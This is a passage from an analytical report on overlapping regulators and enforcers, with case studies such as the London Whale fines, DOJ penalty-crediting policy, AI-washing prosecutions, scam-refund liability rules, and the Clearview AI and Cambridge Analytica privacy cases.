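The same summary reports that individual regulators are more likely to be promoted when their agency moves into topics outside its core expertise. Buzbee's regulatory commons has the opposite incentive, since an agency that takes on a shared problem gets little credit. Both incentives may exist, because work on a new and prominent subject can help a career more than work on a backlog of small complaints.

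Regulatory overlap also seems to deter takeovers. In *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Iftekhar Hasan and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's regulatory fragmentation made it about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. Analysts' earnings forecasts for such firms also varied more, which suggests that outsiders found them harder to value. After fragmentation fell in 2017, the firms that had been most exposed to it became more likely than others to attract a takeover.

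None of these outcomes measures harm to the public. The studies would show higher costs and lower profits for a product's maker whether a second agency kept a dangerous product off the market or only required a form that the first agency had already collected. The fall in the number of competitors is also ambiguous, because some of the missing firms might have served customers well and others might have cheated them. Overlap can therefore be worth having even if it is expensive for firms, but whether it is worth having cannot be determined from these figures.

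### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision allows a more direct comparison of enforcers. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of these banks the two alternate regular examinations on a fixed schedule. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on factors such as capital, loan quality and management. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank. Because neither the bank nor the supervisors choose whose turn it is, a consistent difference in the ratings should reflect the supervisors rather than the bank.

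Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns on assets under federal examiners.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the difference in leniency between supervisors was related to how much weight each gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to the supervisors' resources. A state official may reasonably worry that a harsh rating will reduce lending in a town that is already struggling. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

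This study comes closer to measuring harm than the work on fragmentation does. In states where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. Weak local economies could contribute to both leniency and failures, but the correlation suggests that the federal examiners' extra downgrades contained useful information.

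The result also shows a limit of the models of independent enforcers, which usually assume that every enforcer is equally likely to catch a violation. If a state examiner spots a serious problem 20% of the time and a federal examiner 40%, one examination by each would catch 52% of problems, compared with 36% for two state examinations and 64% for two federal ones. Alternating between supervisors limits the damage a lenient one can do, but having the stricter one examine every time is better unless it is often wrong.

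### Bank filings outside the SEC's system

Dividing a task between agencies can also make information harder to find. Most listed American companies file their reports with the SEC, which publishes them in its EDGAR database. Listed banks without a holding company file the same forms with their banking regulator instead, through a separate system called FDICconnect. *Fragmented Securities Regulation*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Sehwa Kim and Seil Kim, describes how they used this difference to test whether the place of filing matters.

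Kim and Kim studied the form on which company insiders report trades in their own company's shares. Investors watch these forms closely because an executive who buys shares may know something good about the company. The study matched banks that file on FDICconnect with banks that file on EDGAR by size, capital, loans and deposits. When a form on EDGAR showed that an insider had bought shares, the price jumped within seconds. The same news on FDICconnect produced almost no immediate reaction, and prices took about ten trading days to catch up.

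The two groups of banks might have differed in some other way, so Kim and Kim also looked at earnings announcements, which banks usually make in press releases before filing anything. For most sizes of good or bad news, the two groups' share prices reacted about equally, so the filing system probably caused the delay found in the insider-trading results.

*Fragmented Securities Regulation, Information-Processing Costs, and Insider Trading*, another version of the study, by Kim and Kim, looked at who gained. Only large investors traded more on the FDICconnect forms than on the EDGAR ones, so they could profit from the delay while smaller investors did not. Insiders at these banks also sold more shares before the public learned of enforcement actions or poor earnings. People who bought those shares probably lost money, so this is one of the few findings on overlap that concern harm to anyone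 other than the regulated firm.

Banks have some choice over which system they file in. Zions Bancorp, Bank OZK and others have dissolved their holding companies, which moved their filings to the less visible system. Kim and Kim link such moves to the heavier regulation that followed the financial crisis, and do not claim that any bank made the change to hide its insiders' trades.

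## Financial enforcement records

Finance has the longest record of several enforcers pursuing one firm over the same events. Researchers can use its case files to examine what each enforcer added and whom none of them pursued.

### Five fines for one trading loss

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A team in London had built up positions so large that the press nicknamed one of its traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. JPMorgan overstated the portfolio's value in its first-quarter results and had to correct the results in July.

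Four regulators announced settlements with JPMorgan Chase on September 19, 2013: the SEC, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, followed on October 16. The table draws on the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), the Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013), the FCA's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. fined £137,610,000 for serious failings*, and releases by the OCC (2013) and the CFTC (2013).

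| Regulator | Penalty | Company fined | Conduct penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | $300 million | The bank | Weak oversight of the trading, its pricing and its risk models |
| SEC | $200 million | The holding company | Misstated results, weak accounting controls, an audit committee kept uninformed |
| Federal Reserve | $200 million | The holding company | Failure to tell the board and the Federal Reserve about known weaknesses |
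| FCA | £137.6 million (about $220 million) | The bank | Weak controls, and concealing losses from the FCA |
| CFTC | $100 million | The bank | Reckless selling that disregarded its effect on market prices |

The five penalties come to about $1.02 billion, or a sixth of the trading loss. The CFTC's fine was the smallest and the easiest to justify as an addition to the others. On February 29, 2012, just before the portfolio's month-end valuation, the traders sold more than $7 billion of one credit index, which made up over 90% of the market's net volume that day. The other four regulators penalized how JPMorgan managed and reported its positions, while the CFTC addressed the danger to everyone else who relied on that market's prices.

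The SEC's case was also distinct because it concerned false figures given to investors. The SEC obtained an admission of wrongdoing and left open the possibility of paying the $200 million to the investors harmed. The Federal Reserve and the FCA each punished the firm for failing to keep them informed as its supervisors, which a fine from only one regulator might not have deterred. The OCC's fine was the largest and overlapped most with the others, because the SEC and the FCA also found poor controls. The regulators did not explain in their announcements whether they reduced their fines because of the others. The only discount they described was the FCA's standard 30% for settling early, which reduced its fine from £196.6 million.

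Even the EU's ne bis in idem rule would have given JPMorgan at most a partial defense, because two regulators fined the holding company and three fined the bank.

All five also came after the loss. The FCA found that some of the flaws in JPMorgan's valuation controls dated from 2007, so they had lasted through about five years of supervision by several authorities. The most useful and least noticed public action may have been the order that the OCC and the Federal Reserve (2013) issued in January 2013, eight months before the fines, requiring JPMorgan to repair its risk management.

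Coordinating the timing also had a drawback. O'Malia (2013), in *Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia Regarding JPMorgan's Use of Manipulative Device*, dissented from the CFTC's settlement because he thought the agency had rushed to join a deal that other regulators had brokered. He objected that it had not established whether JPMorgan had manipulated prices, a more serious charge, and that it had settled the first case under a new legal power before any court could define "manipulative device." The CFTC replied, in effect, that it had investigated for 17 months. O'Malia's objection about the missing definition is the stronger one, since every later defendant would face the same undefined term.

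The CFTC had no financial motive for joining in. Chilton (2013), in *Concurrence of Commissioner Bart Chilton in the Matter of JPMorgan Chase, N.A*, complained that the agency had handed a billion dollars in penalties and settlements to the Treasury the day before a government shutdown halted most of its work. An agency that cannot keep its fines has one less reason to pile on, but the fines also do not help it monitor the market.

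The criminal and SEC cases against individuals both relied on Iksil, and they failed together. In August 2013 the Justice Department announced criminal charges against two of his colleagues, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, and the SEC sued them too. Iksil had agreed to testify in return for not being prosecuted. A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo in April 2015, and according to SEC Actions' *USAO Moves To Dismiss Charges Related To London Whale*, American officials had concluded that seeking Grout from France would be futile.

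Civil cases usually wait for criminal ones, but because the defendants, two former J.P. Morgan traders, were abroad, the court let the SEC's suit go first. Fox Business' *SEC to Drop Civil Charges Against Ex-J.P. Morgan 'London Whale' Traders* reports that the defense used the civil case to question witnesses and gather documents. Its lawyers learned of a 400-page memoir by Iksil that appeared to contradict the government's account, and passed what they found to both sets of enforcers. Prosecutors dropped their case in July 2017, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil, and the SEC dropped its own in August. If the two men were innocent, the civil case helped them in a way the criminal case alone might not have. But because both cases depended on the same witness, the second added little to enforcement.

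### Crediting one fine against another

The Justice Department adopted its policy against piling on in May 2018. Under its *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, Department lawyers may not unfairly use the threat of prosecution to extract civil payments, and the Department's units should coordinate to avoid duplicate fines for the same misconduct. The duty is weaker when outside enforcers are involved, since the Department "should also endeavor, as appropriate" to consider what the company is paying them. Prosecutors weigh the seriousness of the misconduct, the penalties required by statute, whether coordination would cause delay, and how promptly the company disclosed the misconduct.

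The usual method is crediting, in which prosecutors set the full penalty and then treat part of it as satisfied by money paid to someone else. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* (Brewster 2025) gives the figures for ABB, a Swiss engineering company that settled in 2022 over bribes to officials at South Africa's state electricity company. The case fell under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which covers bribes to foreign officials by American firms and foreign firms listed in the United States.

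| Authority | Amount set | Amount collected after credits |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | $315 million | $72.5 million |
| SEC | $147.5 million | $75 million |
| South Africa | $157.5 million | $157.5 million |
| Switzerland | $11 million | $11 million |
| Germany | $11 million | $11 million |
| Total | $642 million | $327 million |

The Justice Department credited ABB for the three foreign payments and for $63 million it paid the SEC. The SEC counted ABB's earlier settlement with South Africa as meeting its own demand for the company's profits and interest. These credits halved ABB's total bill, and the largest share went to South Africa, the country the bribery had harmed.

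Companies now find it harder to get credit for fines paid to other American authorities. *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025) told prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division to consider where the other authority's fine goes. Criminal fines mostly go to the Crime Victims Fund, which supports victims of crime in general. If a regulator's fine goes to the Treasury's general fund instead, prosecutors should generally refuse to credit it against the criminal penalty. They should also refuse credit that would reduce compensation to the victims of the scheme, unless the other authority has an effective way to compensate them. When the other authority is foreign, prosecutors have more discretion to consider who investigated and where the harm occurred. The company must ask for coordination early and must normally pay the other authority within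 a year.

This rule makes sense for victims, but it brings back some of the stacking of penalties that the 2018 policy was meant to reduce. A company can now pay two American authorities in full for the same conduct because of where one of them deposits its fines.

The 2018 policy seems to remain in force. In March 2026, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Rationalizing Enforcement in the U.S. Financial System* called it a notable exception to the general lack of rules requiring enforcers to coordinate. The same month, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* announced that all its prosecutors would decline to charge companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and put things right, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. The policy excludes antitrust cases. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases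 First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* points out that a report made only to a regulator generally does not qualify. A company that reports only to the SEC may therefore lose its protection from prosecution.

There is little evidence that the policy changed anything. American officials began crediting foreign fines in 2016, two years before the policy existed. That year the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht settled for $2.6 billion, of which Brazil was to receive 80% and the United States 10%. Brewster's yearly figures show the most sharing in 2016, 2018 and 2020, which she attributes to a few very large cases. Paul Weiss' *2024 Year in Review* reports that American agencies credited $408 million in foreign penalties in 2024 bribery cases, so the practice was well established by then.

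An early case fits the policy better. In July 2018 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Credit Suisse agreed to a $47 million criminal penalty for giving jobs to friends and relatives of Chinese officials. The SEC took nearly $25 million in profits and nearly $5 million in interest, and Fox Rothschild (2018) wrote that the SEC's handling of the case apparently acknowledged the new policy. But the policy binds only the Justice Department. In December 2019, Law360's *More Joint SEC/CFTC Actions Raise Concerns Over Piling On* (2019) still described the risk that parallel penalties would exceed what was needed to deter misconduct or repair the harm.

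The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which companies partly fund, reports that total, average and median financial penalties have risen over roughly 25 years. It cannot tell whether conduct got worse or agencies sought larger penalties. It also finds that agencies often fail to collect what they are owed and disclose little about their collection efforts.

American prosecutors have been less willing to let another country's fine end a case. After Norway fined its own oil company, Statoil, $3 million for bribing Iranian officials, the Justice Department made the company pay another $10.5 million. Brewster explains that American officials fear companies will race to the most lenient enforcer, and refusing to defer protects against that.

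This arrangement depends heavily on the United States, however. A February 2025 executive order suspended enforcement of the FCPA, and new guidelines followed in June. In *Rachel Brewster on the Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, an interview with the trade publication Corporate Crime Reporter, Brewster knew of no global settlements under the current administration. Other governments had for years mostly left foreign bribery cases to the United States. Whether they now bring more cases should show how much they had relied on it.

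### False claims about AI

Financial enforcers have also brought the clearest cases against firms that exaggerate or invent their use of AI, a practice often called AI-washing. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers. Toronto-based Delphia had claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its machine-learning models used clients' data, including their social media activity, to choose investments, but it had no such capability. San Francisco-based Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" that it could not back up. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

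Both cases depended on rules for registered advisers, which let the SEC penalize statements to clients without proving deliberate fraud or any loss. Registration also let SEC staff inspect Delphia. When examiners asked in 2021, the company admitted that it had not used its clients' data as claimed, but some of its marketing repeated the claim until 2023. The SEC, the enforcer best placed to stop the claim, therefore knew about it roughly two and a half years before the penalty.

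The alleged fraud at Nate was far larger. Nate sold a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any website automatically. On April 9, 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan both brought cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

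| | SEC settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions | SEC case against Saniger | Criminal case against Saniger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The companies | The founder | The founder |
| Proof needed | Negligence is enough for some charges | Usually intent or recklessness, more likely than not | Intent, beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Possible result | Fines and orders to stop | Fines, repayment of gains, a ban on running listed companies | Up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts, and restitution |

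Only the prosecutors could threaten prison, which matters when a company has already run out of money, as Nate did in January 2023. Only the SEC could ask a court to bar Saniger from running a listed company under the lower standard of proof. Its suit could continue after an acquittal, and a conviction would settle much of it. These different remedies justify double coverage better than two fines would. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the SEC has had to go to court for a contested fraud fine anyway, so bringing its case alongside a criminal one adds less work than it once did.

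Neither authority charged anyone else at Nate. The investors were the alleged victims, though venture capital firms can ask for a demonstration and pay an engineer to check it. *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that people were doing much of the work. Auditors normally check a company's accounts and have no duty to test whether its software works as advertised, and a private start-up may not be audited. The contractors saw every purchase, but nothing suggests they knew what investors had been told.

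These are hard to call gaps in the sense used so far, because none of the three had broken a duty that a regime failed to enforce. The weakness was that nobody outside the company had to examine the software before anyone handed over money. Registered advisers are at least subject to examination, but wealthy investors who buy shares in a private start-up mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

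### Which firm pays for a scam

When a criminal tricks someone into sending money, several firms could usually have prevented it. A social network may have carried the fake advertisement, and a telephone company may have delivered the fake message. The victim's bank sent the money, and another bank opened the account that received it. Governments have recently written rules on which of these firms should pay, and these rules are a more direct test of shared responsibility than fines are.

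Since October 7, 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund customers who are deceived into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 and normally within five business days. The customer's bank then recovers half from the receiving bank. It may hold back up to £100, though not from a vulnerable customer, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or complicit. Before this, most refunds were made under a voluntary code, and the receiving bank seldom paid much.

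Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, covers phishing scams, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organization, obtains the customer's login details and moves the money without authorization. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed any of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts and providing a switch that freezes the account. If the bank met all its duties but the telephone company failed any of its own, such as filtering text messages for known phishing links, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

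Suppose a criminal takes £10,000 from a bank customer. In one version, the customer sends the money to a fake investment firm advertised online. In the other, a text message leads the customer to a copy of the bank's website, and the criminal uses the captured password to take the money. British rules on unauthorized payments, which are older than the equal split, cover the second version. The table assumes a customer who was neither vulnerable nor grossly negligent, and a British bank that deducts the £100.

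| Scam and country | Customer | Customer's bank | Receiving bank | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment, UK | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 | £0 |
| Fake investment, Singapore | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Phishing, UK | Up to £35 | £9,965 or more | £0 | £0 |
| Phishing, Singapore, bank failed a duty | £0 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Phishing, Singapore, only the telephone company failed | £0 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
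| Phishing, Singapore, both complied | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Neither the platform that carried the advertisement nor the receiving bank in Singapore pays anything in any row, although the criminal needed a bank account to receive the money.

Each country's rules weaken a different incentive. A British bank that could stop this scam by spending £6,000 has no financial reason to do so, because its share of the loss is only £4,950. This is Holmström's team problem with two members. Singapore's order of liability avoids it by putting the entire loss on one firm, but a firm that has completed its list of duties gains nothing by doing more. One duty requires banks to hold or block suspicious transfers when an account with at least S$50,000 loses over half its balance within a day. The £10,000 theft in the example is roughly S$17,000, so it would never trigger this check alone. The telephone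 company also pays nothing if the bank has failed in its duties too, however bad the company's own filtering was.

The first British results are good for victims. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that banks returned 88% of the money lost in cases within the rules, or about £112 million, during the first nine months. In 2023 they had returned 67% of losses, though that figure covers a somewhat different set of cases. The effect on prevention is less certain. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8% fewer of these scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the money lost rose by 12% to £257.5 million. It also found that about 70% of cases in 2024 began online, with firms that the refund rule does not cover.

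Singapore's police recorded S$456 million in scam losses in the first half of 2025, about 13% less than a year before. The framework can account for little of that fall, because it doesn't cover scams in which the victims make the transfers themselves, as they did in most reported scams. Since July 2025, the police have been able to address some of those cases by restricting the bank account of someone who is about to pay a scammer and will not be persuaded otherwise.

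Australia's law can cover the widest range of firms. The Scams Prevention Framework Act of February 2025 lets the government require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, with maximum fines of more than A$50 million. To get compensation, a victim must show that a firm failed in its duties, and if several did, they share the payment. Each firm therefore has a reason to blame the others, so the Act sends disputes to a single ombudsman. The duties apply only once the government designates a sector, and in late 2025 the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and the detailed codes. Until victims bring claims, it will be unclear whether the ombudsman can divide blame among a bank, a carrier and a social network.

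In the EU, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules that will take effect after a transition period. If a scammer impersonates a customer's bank, the bank must refund the customer, who must report the fraud to the police. A platform that was told about fraudulent content and left it up must then compensate the payment firm that paid the refund. The customer deals with one firm and does not have to work out who was at fault, and that firm has the motive and the lawyers to pursue the platform.

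Of the four rules, the British one did the most to place a duty on a party that could act but had not been doing so, namely the bank where the criminal keeps an account. It is also the only one with a record of refunds to judge. Its omission of platforms is serious, and the EU's rule for recovering money from them would be the natural addition. However, that rule applies only after someone notifies the platform, so the platform would still owe nothing for the first victims of a new advertisement.

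## Privacy enforcement records

Britain's refund rule for scams works largely because the banks that owe the refunds are in Britain. Privacy regulators often deal with companies that have no office, staff or bank account in the regulator's country. Six European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, a New York company.

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and social media and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets every other picture of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. Clearview is the creator, and the police forces and companies that search its database are the deployers.

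### Clearview's fines

The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, and campaigners led by the British group Privacy International then filed complaints with regulators in five European countries. All five found Clearview's practices unlawful, according to the group's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Dutch regulator later reached the same conclusion.

| Country | Date | Penalty |
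|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine, only an order to delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations |

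Clearview's fines in euros total €95.7 million, or €100.8 million if the extra Dutch penalty has reached its maximum. The Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that the company had paid none of this by April 2025 (Solomon, *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, 2025).

The obstacles to collecting fines from Clearview are mundane. Greek officials tried to deliver their decision through the consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce a European privacy fine, and the Greek tax authority cannot seize assets outside Greece. Italy's state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. The Greek regulator had considered a reprimand, but chose the maximum fine as a signal, without expecting payment.

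Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine* reports that the French regulator threatened a further €100,000 for each day of non-compliance. The regulator later imposed €5.2 million, which equals 52 days at that rate. A daily penalty works only if the company fears having to pay it, so this one was no more effective against Clearview than the original fine.

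The GDPR normally gives a company with a European headquarters one lead regulator. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so every national regulator could act for its own residents, which is probably also why the fines don't break the rule against double punishment. Clearview therefore faced more privacy regulators than Google or Meta would have for the same conduct. But none of them had a way to collect, so another fine would only have added to the unpaid total.

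The regulators' deletion orders threatened Clearview more than the fines did. Hoan Ton-That, its founder and former chief executive, said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, so the company could not delete French residents' data. Clearview argued in its British appeal that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

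### The British appeal and the Austrian complaint

The British fine came from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. In 2023 a tribunal decided that the ICO had no jurisdiction over Clearview, which served foreign law enforcement and government agencies. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025, upholding three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. The higher tribunal decided that Clearview's work relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK, which brings a foreign company under British privacy law, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt it.

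The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on October 19–21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute, mostly through the arguments of Privacy International, which intervened on the ICO's side. The group argues that the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people. If only its customers do the monitoring, Clearview can still argue that British law does not reach services to foreign states. Privacy International replies that immunity belongs to governments, not their contractors.

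No judgment had appeared by early December. If the ICO wins, the case returns to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine was justified. The ICO would then face the same collection problem as its EU counterparts.

The Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI on October 28, 2025. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the complaint could expose Clearview's executives to personal liability and jail. The GDPR lets member states create their own criminal penalties, and Austria's include up to a year in prison for using unlawfully obtained data for profit.

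A prosecution would put pressure on people who might want to travel to Europe, while the fines fall on a company that does not need to operate there. The Dutch regulator has also investigated whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Both face a practical obstacle, since Austria would probably struggle to get an American executive extradited over a privacy offence.

### What American plaintiffs obtained

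Clearview could not ignore American courts so easily. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies to get consent before they collect people's faceprints. The case ended in a consent order in May 2022. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, the order bars Clearview from giving most private companies anywhere in the country access to its database. It also bars Clearview from selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

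Clearview has since sold only to government agencies and their contractors. The order was only part of the cause, because Clearview had told a court in 2020 that it was canceling its private customers' accounts. But the order made that change permanent and enforceable, which no European regulator has managed. It did not restrict the company's main market. DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), an entry in a database of AI litigation, notes that Clearview may still contract with the federal government and other states. The ban on sales to Illinois police expires in May 2027.

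A separate class action sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 the parties agreed on a stake in the company. If Clearview went public or changed hands, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the settlement's approval. Members of the Illinois group would each get ten shares of the proceeds, those in the California, New York and Virginia groups five, and everyone else one.

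Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* valued the American class's stake in Clearview at around $51.75 million, which implies that the company was worth about $225 million. The European fines total roughly $100 million, so collecting them would have taken more than 40% of that value and left much less for the class. Enforcers who pursue a company with limited assets compete for the same money, even when their legal claims do not overlap.

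Public Citizen, the consumer group whose lawyers represented two objectors, argued that the settlement effectively made victims endorse the activity they were suing over. A stake in Clearview does give them a financial interest in the company selling more searches. In July 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit canceled the settlement for a different reason in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026). Every representative who had approved it belonged to one of the favored state groups, and nobody represented the people who would get a single share.

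The court did not object in principle to a settlement that gave the class a stake in Clearview or left the company's business unchanged. An injunction for the Illinois class would have to go beyond the ACLU's order, so the ACLU's success had weakened the class's best argument for stopping Clearview. The case has returned to the trial court, and the settlement has paid class members nothing.

### The police forces that used the tool

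Regulators also acted against police forces that used Clearview. In February 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had searched Clearview's database without authorization. It also ordered staff training and told the police to inform the people whose data they had sent to Clearview, where secrecy rules allowed. Later that year Finland's regulator reprimanded its National Police Board because a unit that investigates child sexual abuse had tried Clearview.

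In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner concluded in June 2021 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using Clearview. The force, which had at first denied using it, disputed the commissioner's reading of the law but agreed to change how it approves new technology. Clearview had left Canada in July 2020, while privacy commissioners were investigating it.

These cases were small, but a police force cannot ignore its own country's regulator. The Swedish fine moved public money from one part of the state to another, so any deterrent effect probably came from embarrassment and the accompanying orders. The Dutch regulator has warned organizations that they risk large penalties for using Clearview. By September 2024, Clearview said it had no customers in the EU.

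That is consistent with action against deployers working where fines on the creator failed, but it does not prove it. Clearview may have stayed away because its legal position in Europe was hopeless. In Canada, it left before the commissioner ruled against the police.

Action against European police also protects people only from searches by European police. Photographs of Greek residents can stay in Clearview's database, where American agencies can search them. European regulators have no authority over US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which pays Clearview, according to Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories* (July 2026).

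American plaintiffs could have pursued some deployers. The class action named the department store chain Macy's as a defendant, and lawyers for some of the original plaintiffs wanted to sue Clearview's customers as a group. The lawyers who took over the case settled with Clearview instead.

### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

Cambridge Analytica collapsed after the scandal over its misuse of Facebook users' data, and Facebook, which had supplied the data, paid penalties. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. Facebook let such apps collect data about users' friends, so about 300,000 installations exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that profiled American voters. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 but did not tell the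 people affected until after newspapers reported it in March 2018.

| Who acted against Facebook or its leaders | Date | Amount | What they alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | October 2018 | £500,000 | Giving app developers access to people's data without clear consent, and failing to keep it secure |
| FTC | July 2019 | $5 billion | Breaking a 2012 privacy order by deceiving users about their control over their data |
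| SEC | July 2019 | $100 million | Telling investors that misuse of data might happen, when the company knew that it had |
| Facebook users | Settled December 2022 | $725 million | Sharing their data with outsiders without permission |
| Shareholders, suing directors and officers | Settled July 2025 | $190 million, for the company | Failing to make the company obey the 2012 order |

The FTC's fine made up about 86% of what Facebook itself paid. The ICO's fine was the maximum under the British law in force at the time, and Facebook earned that much revenue in about six minutes. Facebook appealed the ICO's fine, then paid it in 2019 without admitting liability.

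The listed cases overlapped less than they appear to. The SEC protected investors, and the ICO acted for people in the UK. The FTC and the users' lawyers pursued much the same deception of the same Americans, but the FTC's $5 billion went to the Treasury, so users could get compensation only through the lawsuit. The shareholders tried to make the company's leaders personally pay part of the cost.

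The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It could fine Facebook only because the company had agreed to the 2012 order after an earlier case. That order did not prevent the breach, although it required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to check its privacy program every two years. The auditor told the FTC in 2017 that the controls were effective, even though the period it reviewed included the month when Facebook learned of Cambridge Analytica. In 2023, after the $5 billion fine, the FTC accused the company of breaking the 2020 version of the order as well.

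Cambridge Analytica began insolvency proceedings in May 2018, less than two months after the press reports, and blamed them for driving away its customers. Its affiliate SCL Elections pleaded guilty to ignoring an ICO order to give an American professor his data, and a court fined it £15,000. In December 2019, after Cambridge Analytica had stopped doing business, the FTC ordered it to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it, but did not impose a fine. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted a seven-year ban on running British companies, which the Insolvency Service secured because his firms had offered unethical services to clients.

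The size of the penalties matched the companies' assets more closely than their blame. Facebook had been careless with data that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica misused deliberately, but it was solvent, had offices in both countries and needed to keep operating there. Bad publicity put Cambridge Analytica out of business before any regulator did. Clearview also received bad publicity, but its remaining customers were government agencies that mostly did not mind.

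### Location data from phone companies

American phone companies sold access to customers' locations to firms called aggregators, which resold it. Each company in the chain relied on the next one to get the customer's consent. One buyer, the prison telephone company Securus, let law enforcement officers look up a phone's location if they uploaded a legal document. A Missouri sheriff, Cory Hutcheson, uploaded irrelevant papers, including parts of an insurance policy, and tracked people without a warrant. The New Hampshire robocall case involved a similar chain of unchecked assurances.

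Press reports in 2018 prompted the FCC to investigate. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. All four paid and then challenged the fines in court. One federal appeals court canceled AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the fines on Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. That split led to the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that such fines are lawful but not binding.

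Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, would have returned the money because the carriers paid it believing they had to. Together they paid about $196 million, while Steve Kramer is not known to have paid anything under the same kind of order. The carriers said that no company wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". Unlike Kramer, each carrier depends on the FCC for licenses and approvals.

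The FCC did not fine LocationSmart or Zumigo, the main aggregators involved, because the privacy rule it applied covers telephone carriers but not the firms that buy their data. Hutcheson, at the other end of the chain, pleaded guilty to federal charges and received six months in prison. Enforcers therefore punished the carriers and one abusive user, but not the aggregators between them.

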